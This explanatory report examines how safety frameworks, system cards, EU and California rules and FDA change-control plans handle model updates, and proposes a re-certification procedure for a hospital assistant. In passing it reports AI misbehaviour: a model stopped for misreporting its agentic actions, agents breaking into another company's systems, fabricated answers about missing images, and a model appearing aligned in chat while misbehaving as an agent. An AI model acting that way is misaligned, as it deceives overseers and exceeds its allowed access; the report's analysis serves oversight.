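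This is the best evidence that OpenAI now treats dishonesty as a reason to stop a launch. In 2025 it used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but in 2026 poor results on such tests helped stop a major model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Astra was a prominent new release, however, and its failures were in what it did and reported as an agent. It isn't clear whether OpenAI would also hold back a small update to an existing model for guessing more often when information was missing.

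OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes alignment tests run when employees start using a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds monitoring during training and use, as well as adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These checks give the company more chances to notice a change than it had in April 2025.

### When the safety frameworks require new tests

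The largest laboratories also publish frameworks that set out when they will assess a model for severe risks. The frameworks combine triggers based on how much a model has changed with triggers based on how much time has passed.

Anthropic's rules have become less numerical. The first version of its policy, from 2023, required tests at least every three months. Anthropic (2026) says it once finished a round three days late and lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work. From October 2024, the policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used with the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase. These triggers remained in version 2.2, from May 2025.

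Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer uses the earlier triggers. Under this version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of severe misalignment or automated AI research. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, introduced Risk Reports. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on December 2.

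OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers frontier models. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models if their capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly. OpenAI was revising this framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in the European Union and California.

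Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to run new tests after a sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 3, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour, but not whether its answers disclose gaps in its knowledge.

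| Framework | What leads to new tests or analysis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis after a significant rise in capability or risk |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A review every six months for its most capable models, an update if the case for accepting the risks is materially weaker, and optional lighter tests when it releases an updated model |
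| Google DeepMind, first version | A sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning |

Capability triggers can lead a company to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

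### Would a less candid patch trigger new tests?

Suppose a provider updates the hospital's assistant to write shorter replies, and it now asks for a patient's missing weight half as often. It is no better at biology, programming or anything else the frameworks track.

Anthropic's version 3.4 would not require a separate analysis of such a patch, because the patch makes the model no more capable and adds no catastrophic risk. The next Risk Report would cover the patched model if it was still in use, but that could be six months later, and the report would focus on catastrophic risks. Under version 2.2, the patch would have counted towards the six months of accumulated improvements, but the resulting tests would also have concerned catastrophic risks. The change from numerical triggers to judgment therefore matters little for this kind of patch.

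OpenAI could also leave its risk report unchanged if the model's capabilities had not materially changed. It might run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but it commits only to running them "from time to time". It would use these tests to find out whether severe risks need more protection or the risk report needs an update.

The frameworks cover some forms of dishonesty. One of OpenAI's risk categories, loss of control, includes a model's ability to evade detection. Anthropic considers whether a model tends to deceive or manipulate people, because a deceptive model could sabotage the company's work. A laboratory might do a new analysis if a model concealed its actions from its developers, but almost certainly wouldn't if the model guessed children's weights.

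Anthropic acknowledges that its policy focuses on catastrophic risks and that it handles other concerns elsewhere. Protection against an update that makes a model less candid therefore comes from ordinary launch reviews, like the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders can't easily predict the outcome of such a review, because the company decides how bad a result has to be to stop a launch. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with OpenAI's decision but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

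### Results carried over from earlier versions

System cards cover more kinds of behaviour than the frameworks do and often include tests of hallucination and deception. But a card may combine results from several versions of a model.

OpenAI's system card for o1, from December 2024, disclosed that some of its safety tests used an earlier version of the model than the one released. OpenAI tested the version it released on December 5 for hallucinations and disallowed content. Its tests for severe risks, and those by outside red teams, who try to provoke harmful behaviour, used an earlier "near-final" checkpoint. The released version was better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI judged that the earlier results for severe risks still applied because the base model was the same and the changes were incremental. It released another version on December 17 and noted that the card didn't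 cover it.

Carrying over those results was reasonable for capabilities that depend mostly on the base model. It would be riskier for abstention, because a model that follows instructions more strictly may also answer when it should not. In Moon's experiment, for instance, asking for a short reply undid trained abstention.

The GPT-5.2 addendum of December 2025 carried over much of its description of safeguards from the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards, but OpenAI tested the new model again for hallucinations and deception. The new tests showed that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than its predecessors to make up answers about images missing from the request, which the earlier models' results would not have revealed. OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts with strict output requirements, such as an instruction to reply only with a whole number. The model prioritized the required format over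 saying that there was no image.

One of the simplest forecasts in OpenAI's simulation study carried over old results, assuming that each unwanted behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the old one. Replaying conversations gave much better forecasts for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison was bound to favour replay because it left out behaviours that had barely changed, for which old results would still be roughly right. But a developer can't tell which behaviours those are without testing the new version.

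Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses catastrophic risks, also uses evidence from earlier models. It argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects them in every situation. One of its four supporting arguments is Anthropic's experience with earlier models, and the others include an alignment assessment and an analysis of how the company trained the models. Past experience can reasonably support this conclusion, but it is weaker evidence when a new version has been trained differently.

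System cards from 2026 still include tests of honest behaviour. OpenAI mentions lying about tools as one of the categories it reports, and refers readers to the GPT-5.5 card for its categories of misalignment. It also compares a new model's honesty with its predecessor's, as the two tests on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse show. But a good result on these tests doesn't show that a model's stated confidence is accurate. As an earlier section noted, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* found no calibration measurements in the reports it lists for any release after GPT-4. A hospital can therefore learn from a card whether a model lies about its actions, but probably not where to set a confidence threshold.

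### European rules for changed models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and safety. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

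Under the Code, a provider sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe this explanation no longer holds. If a deliberate change to the model is the reason, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also supply an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets in advance, for instance by time, compute or stage of development.

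One exception to the six-monthly update applies to models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already had a full assessment. The comparison concerns systemic risks, so a new version could count as similarly safe even if it stated its confidence less accurately.

The Code is broader than OpenAI's summary of it in that its examples of reasons to update a report include material changes in a model's "propensities", or tendencies, as well as its capabilities. It lists the tendency to hallucinate among the propensities that providers should consider. OpenAI's framework gives changes in capability, changes in use and serious incidents as examples, but not changes in propensity. The framework also says that the company "may" run lighter tests, whereas signatories of the Code commit to running them.

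For most patches, a change in how often the model declines to answer is probably too minor to count as a systemic risk. It is harder to dismiss in a model that hundreds of millions of people consult about their health, since a small rise in confident guesses could affect many patients. But the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's framework covers only those four.

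Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. Under the same guidelines, further training by the original provider is part of the existing model's life cycle and doesn't create a new model.

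Few customers will come anywhere near that limit. A common estimate of the number of calculations in training is

$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so the limit, a third of that, is about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on 5 million tokens of pharmacology questions, it uses about 2.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, one millionth of the limit.

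Compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 ordinary examples could remove most of a model's refusals. The compute limit spares small companies a heavy burden, but because of it, these rules would not require the hospital to test whether its fine-tune had made the model less safe or less candid. Other rules, including those for medical devices, may still apply.

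### California's law and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report describes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators.

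The law leaves large developers much of the decision about when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new report, but they must explain in a published framework how they decide. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets this law, but the framework doesn't define a substantial modification. It sets out when the company will update its reports under EU rules and when it may run lighter tests.

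Even a clear definition would offer little protection against lost abstentions. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping with biological weapons or evading its developer's control. Wrong doses given to separate patients over several months would not qualify. A developer could therefore publish everything the law requires about a new version without reporting how often that version abstains.

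There is no comparable federal law, but companies made voluntary commitments when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

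Outside auditors could check which version of a model a company tested and whether the company changed it afterwards, which readers can't confirm from published reports. The auditors would need access to small updates as well as major releases, and they would have to examine honesty as well as catastrophic risks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access like an employee's. This goes further than an outside audit. He also proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.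 During such a pause, users can still encounter changes to existing products, such as a new system prompt.

### What providers promise customers

The frameworks and laws mostly cover what providers must assess or publish. A customer also needs to know how long it can keep using a version it has tested. Providers promise more about access to models than about how those models behave.

A fixed snapshot is the most useful thing providers promise, so the hospital should choose one and avoid aliases. But snapshots have retirement dates, and the replacements OpenAI recommends may abstain on different questions or express confidence differently. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025, it also committed to preserving the weights of these models for as long as the company exists. This could allow it to study or restore an old model,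 but it doesn't give customers the right to keep using one.

Sixty days is enough time to run a few hundred saved questions on both versions, but it may not be enough if the hospital first has to collect the questions, find doctors to grade the answers and refit its confidence threshold. The hospital should have the questions and reference answers ready before a notice arrives.

People who use ChatGPT directly have less control than developers who choose a snapshot, so they depend more on OpenAI's promise to announce subtle updates and their known limitations. The company's release notes now list many small changes, but don't always include the effect on the model's honesty about its limits. In the entry for GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, OpenAI promised fewer caveats but didn't say how this would affect that honesty.

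The timing of a test also determines what a customer can do about a bad result. When OpenAI found the problem with GPT-4o, it still had the previous version and could restore it in about a day. If the hospital finds a similar problem after its old snapshot has been shut down, it can't restore that snapshot, but it can change the prompt, raise the threshold or choose another model.

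## What a sound re-certification procedure would require

Re-certification means testing an updated model against set criteria before anyone applies earlier claims to it. Laboratories mostly choose those criteria themselves, and can decide after seeing the results how bad a result has to be to stop a launch. Medical device makers in the United States can work under a stricter arrangement, agreeing with the regulator beforehand on how they will change a device and what would rule a change out.

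### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, US law has made an exception for changes that the maker described in a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI device into three parts, and the FDA's 2025 version keeps them:

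| Part of the plan | What the maker states |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release, and the results each change must reach |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together |

If a change fails its test, the maker must record the failure and leave the device as it was. The maker may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

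One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still detecting nearly as many real emergencies as the original. A retrained version that meets both conditions can go straight into use. But if the maker discovers that the new version can also predict an emergency before it begins, the maker must submit a new application to add that use, because the plan contains no test for it.

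Few makers of AI medical devices use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, and 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 (16.7%). Inconsistent records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA's database did not match its device summaries for 9 of 34 radiology devices with plans. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or specified how much drift would lead the maker to retrain.

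Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was updated under such a plan. Its developers, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, ran the authorised version and its successor on the same 300 patients (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026). The plan had specified in advance that the new version could be at most 10 percentage points worse at detecting the disease (sensitivity) or at recognising patients without it (specificity).

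| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity, 83 patients with the disease | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, 217 patients without it | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, but the margin was generous. It would still have passed if sensitivity had fallen from 41% to just over 31%, which would mean missing about a quarter of the patients that version 1 finds. The developers trained version 2 on other patients, but they had used these 300 to validate version 1, so they knew a good deal about the test.

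Language models differ from such devices in ways that limit the comparison. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an FDA plan doesn't permit "unrestricted model replacement", which is what happens when a provider changes the base model. A plan also covers only changes that the maker can foresee, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* identifies the same limit in a proposal to adopt such plans in Europe. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes defined in advance from a new assessment, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

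A provider can choose the tests, the pass marks and the consequences of failure before it sees the new version, even though it can't list every behaviour that the next round of training will change. Deciding these in advance is part of the FDA's approach, and it suits language models well.

### The procedure, step by step

The provider would carry out most of the following steps before release. The hospital would then repeat those that depend on its own prompts, thresholds and questions. The procedure as a whole is a proposal, but experiments support several of its steps.

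| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Record the exact configuration | Experiments: Salem and colleagues found that a changed prompt raised errors to twice the limit, and Kaplan that reasoning hid a change |
| 2. Classify the change | Proposal, adapted from the FDA's plans |
| 3. Run core tests and tests aimed at the change | Experiments show that unrelated behaviour can change; the choice of tests is a judgment |
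| 4. Refit confidence thresholds | A proof and experiments by Doula and Mühlhäuser |
| 5. Compare with earlier versions | FDA recommendation and standard statistics; the margin is a judgment |
| 6. Release in stages | Common practice, though OpenAI's small trial in April 2025 missed the sycophancy problem |
| 7. Keep the old version ready | Experience: OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day |

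The record of the configuration should include the snapshot, system prompt, reasoning setting, temperature, search tools and safety filters, as well as the version of the AI judge. For cars, United Nations Regulation 156 requires the maker to have an approved system for managing software updates and to assess whether each update affects anything that regulators approved. This rule is broader than the FDA's plans, which cover chosen changes to one product, because it applies to the maker's handling of every update. An identification number that an inspector can read from the car links its software to the approval. A similar number for language models would let the hospital check that it is using the tested configuration. Apps built on Apple's on-device model currently can't check this.

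**The class of change.** Testing everything after every patch would be wasteful, so the amount of testing should depend on what changed:

| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| System prompt | A shorter core test, plus tests of what the new instruction might disturb |
| Reasoning setting or numerical precision | Full core test in the new configuration; refit thresholds |
| Further training | Full core test with reasoning on and off; refit thresholds |
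| New base model or distilled student | The same, plus a new list of questions the model can't answer |
| Change the provider doesn't describe | Treat as further training |

A change to the prompt still needs an abstention test, because even a request for short replies can undo trained abstention, as Moon found.

The core tests should stay the same from version to version. They should include unanswerable questions of several kinds, answerable questions on the same subjects, questions that ask the model to state its confidence, and both harmful and harmless requests. The tests should also go beyond chat. Kaplan cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts. The model then looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Kaplan also cites Dickson (2025), who found that misaligned replies were about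 twice as common when the prompt asked for structured data. If the hospital's software requires answers in a fixed format, the tests should use that format too.

Further tests depend on the purpose of the update. If the provider wants shorter replies, it should check whether the model still asks for a child's weight when space is limited.

The tester should refit the confidence threshold before the final comparison, because nurses see only the answers that pass it. The comparison needs questions that were not used for the refitting. It should also test both models without a threshold, since a stricter threshold can hide the fact that a model is worse.

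**Staged release.** The hospital can first run the new version in the background while nurses still see the old version's answers. One ward can then switch before the others. But a small first stage can only detect common failures. If the new version makes no dangerous guess in 300 replies to questions with a missing fact, the true rate of such guesses could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

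The FDA asks device makers whether they have criteria and a plan for returning to a previous version. The hospital likewise has to decide in advance which result would trigger a rollback and who can order it. It must save the old prompt and thresholds along with the old snapshot's name, because a threshold fitted to the new version may fail on the old one. The provider has to keep the old snapshot running until the last stage is over. Fibresolve's developers also kept version 1 in service, but to handle missing data. Version 2 needs a measurement of lung capacity, and the software uses version 1 when that is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients.

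### An acceptance rule

Suppose the provider and the hospital agree that abstention on unanswerable questions may fall by at most 2 percentage points. If nurses ask 1,000 such questions a month, this permits up to 20 more answers a month that should have been abstentions. An observed fall of less than 2 points isn't enough to pass, because the true fall may be larger. The rule therefore uses an upper bound:

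$$U = \Delta + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

Here Δ is the observed fall in the abstention rate, *n* is the number of questions put to both versions, and *d* is the share of those questions on which only one version abstains. The update passes if *U*, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true fall, is below 2 points. An update that truly lowers abstention by 2 points has about a 5% chance of passing.

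| Shared questions | Only the old version abstains | Only the new version abstains | Observed fall | Upper bound | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2,000 | 110 | 90 | 1.0 points | 2.2 points | Fails |
| 4,000 | 220 | 180 | 1.0 points | 1.8 points | Passes |

Both tests measured the same fall, but the smaller one can't rule out a fall of more than 2 points. Failing the smaller test means that the provider hasn't yet shown that the update is acceptable, but it doesn't prove that the update is harmful.

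Many testers instead approve an update if they find no statistically significant decline, which makes approval easier with a small test because it is less likely to detect a real decline. On a 200-question test, the old version might abstain on 14 questions that the new one answers, and the new version on 6 that the old one answers. The abstention rate falls by 4 points, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level, so these testers would approve the update. It clearly fails the acceptance rule, because the upper bound on the fall is 7.6 points.

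The provider should choose the number of questions before the test. If the versions differ on 10% of questions, an update that doesn't change the abstention rate passes a 2,000-question test about 88% of the time. An update that lowers the rate by 1 percentage point passes a 4,000-question test only 64% of the time, and needs about 6,200 questions for an 80% chance of passing. The provider must not simply repeat a failed test, because an update that lowers the rate by 2 points has a 5% chance of passing once but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The FDA's limit on retesting guards against this.

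The bound is also valid only if the standard error is accurate. According to Messing (2026), whom Kaplan cites, the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error in the 4,000-question test were twice the calculated one, the bound would be 2.6 points and the update would fail.

Small permitted losses can add up. Ten updates that each lower abstention by 1 point could all pass, yet together they would take it from 60% to 50%. The FDA recommends comparing a modified device with both the original and the most recent version. The 2-point limit should likewise apply to the total fall since the version the hospital first approved, unless the hospital deliberately accepts a new starting point.

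Abstention can't be the only criterion, because a model that declines every question would pass. The rule also needs to limit how far the share of right answers to answerable questions may fall. A third limit should cover lost abstentions, the questions on which the old version abstained and the new one guesses, because there can be many more of these than a net fall of 1 point suggests. Requiring an update to pass every test makes a good update more likely to fail, without making a bad one more likely to pass. If a good update has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. Adding criteria therefore calls for more questions in each test rather than looser margins.

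### Secret and renewed questions

A test loses value if the developer can train on it. Even without training on it, a developer can inflate the results by using the same questions to choose between candidate versions of the model.

Suppose a provider trains ten candidates for the next version. Each would abstain on 60% of unanswerable questions in the long run, and any two behave differently on 15% of the test's 500 questions. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.9 points above a typical candidate by luck alone. If the provider chooses that candidate and reports its score from the same test, it gains an advantage nearly as large as the 2-point margin. A version whose true abstention rate had fallen by 3 points could appear to have lost only about 1. If developers reuse the questions for the next version, they can again favour changes that suit those questions.

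The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the people who develop a device. It also asks makers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. For language models, somebody outside the development team should hold the questions and report only whether the update passed, until the provider has made its decision. Detailed results help developers fix faults, but they also make the test less reliable for later updates, because developers can tune the model to it.

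Secret questions don't stay secret forever, because they pass through the provider's computers each time the hospital sends them to a closed model. The hospital should replace some of them at every update and give the fresh questions to both versions. If the new version's abstention rate is 1 point lower than the old version's on the old questions but 4 points lower on the fresh ones, the old questions are probably no longer a reliable test.

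Some questions should stay fixed and public so that outsiders can repeat the test and follow results over several years. Replacing the other questions also creates a problem when the hospital wants to compare a new version with one the provider has shut down, because the old version can't answer new questions. To prepare, the hospital can ask the original version thousands of questions while it is still available, then lock away the questions and replies. For each update, it would open a different batch, put those questions to the new version, and have the same judge grade the saved and new replies together.

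### Keeping the safety case current

Re-certification has to track which of the claims supported by earlier tests an update has called into question. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues propose a way to maintain one. They borrow two ideas from self-driving cars: arguments that software can partly check, and measured indicators tied to the claims. Their example concerns a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, but the method could also cover its honesty about its limits.

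The hospital's case might contain these entries:

| Claim | Evidence | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks for a missing weight | Abstention test on the current snapshot | A new snapshot, prompt or reasoning setting |
| Answers above the threshold are wrong at most 5% of the time | Threshold fitted to the current version | The same changes, or a rise in errors that the pharmacist finds |
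| The assistant refuses harmful requests | Refusal tests in each category | Any further training |

When the provider announces a new snapshot, the hospital can see at once that all three claims need new evidence. But the system tracks only the claims on its list, so it wouldn't catch a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy if no listed claim covered it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes related proposals for models that learn while in use. Evaluators would state how long a result remains valid, developers would log what the model learned, and a model that changed too much from its tested state would automatically be re-evaluated. The initiative acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. The limit on change is the hardest to define, because a single overall measure can be misleading, as it was in Kini and colleagues' results. A limit for each behaviour, such as the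 2-point rule, is easier to interpret.

The initiative also argues that auditors need continuing access, since a single audit before release gives little information about a system that keeps changing. Bakman and colleagues proved that black-box tests of one version can't guarantee how the next will behave, so this applies to ordinary updates too. Auditors would be well placed to hold the secret questions and to check that the version the provider releases is the one they tested. They would need access to the old and new versions at the same time, and the authority to publish a failure even when the provider pays them.

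### Can providers afford to test small patches?

A provider that changes a model every few weeks might argue that testing each patch with thousands of questions would delay useful fixes, including safety fixes. Running the test is cheap. If 4,000 questions use 1,000 tokens each on two versions, they use 8 million tokens in total, or $80 at $10 per million. Writing good questions takes much longer, about 83 hours if the tester replaces 1,000 of them and each takes five minutes to write and check. Large providers can spread this work over all their customers, but a single hospital can't, so hospitals would do better to share a set of questions.

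Tiered testing reduces the cost further, but a provider could avoid the full test by splitting a large change into small ones. It could also miss small changes that do harm only in combination, as in GPT-4o's April 2025 update. A full test at fixed intervals, comparing the model with the last version that passed one, would address both problems. For an urgent safety fix, the provider could release first and finish the full test within a set number of days, as long as it can still roll the fix back.

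### Who tests a customer's fine-tune?

A laboratory that tests its own model thoroughly may never see what customers build with it. The FDA (2026) has asked for views on a similar problem in a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper isn't guidance and counts 26 questions in it, some of them about files that would give the agency information on the general models inside such devices. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting such a file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to show that their own products are safe. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, monitoring after release may need to include the underlying model as well as the device maker's own software.

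The hospital should likewise test the fine-tuned version before use, because it chose the pharmacology examples and knows how nurses use the assistant. But it can't do this well if the provider changes the original model without notice or shuts down the old snapshot too early. The provider should therefore describe each change, publish core results for the original model and allow enough time to run both versions side by side.

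When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the provider stores the resulting weights and could automatically run the core refusal and abstention tests. This would catch many of the losses in refusal and abstention that harmless training data can cause, without requiring the customer to build its own safety test. With downloadable weights, the provider can't run these tests, so whoever deploys the fine-tuned model has to do all the testing.

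### What if nobody thought to test for the problem?

Tests chosen in advance will always miss some failures, and official reporting systems may miss them too. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline in a device's performance, because the decline isn't a reportable event. Similarly, if an assistant asked for missing patient weights a little less often each month, the change could go unnoticed until someone came to harm.

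*Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends deciding before release what to monitor, how often, who is responsible and which results call for recalibration, rollback or withdrawal. Its suggested measures include calibration and how often staff override the system. The hospital could add a weekly check in which the pharmacist reads 200 replies to questions that lack a necessary fact. If the assistant normally asks for the missing fact in 60% of cases, the standard error for one week is about 3.5 points, so a 5-point fall would be easy to miss. Pooling eight weeks of replies would reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points and make the same fall clear.

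Eight weeks is a long time to use a faulty version, so if the pharmacist finds a single dangerous answer, she shouldn't wait for a statistical result. Reading individual replies can also reveal problems that nobody was counting, such as an assistant that asks for the patient's weight but gives a dose in the same reply. The hospital can then write new questions to test for that problem in the next version before any nurse uses it.
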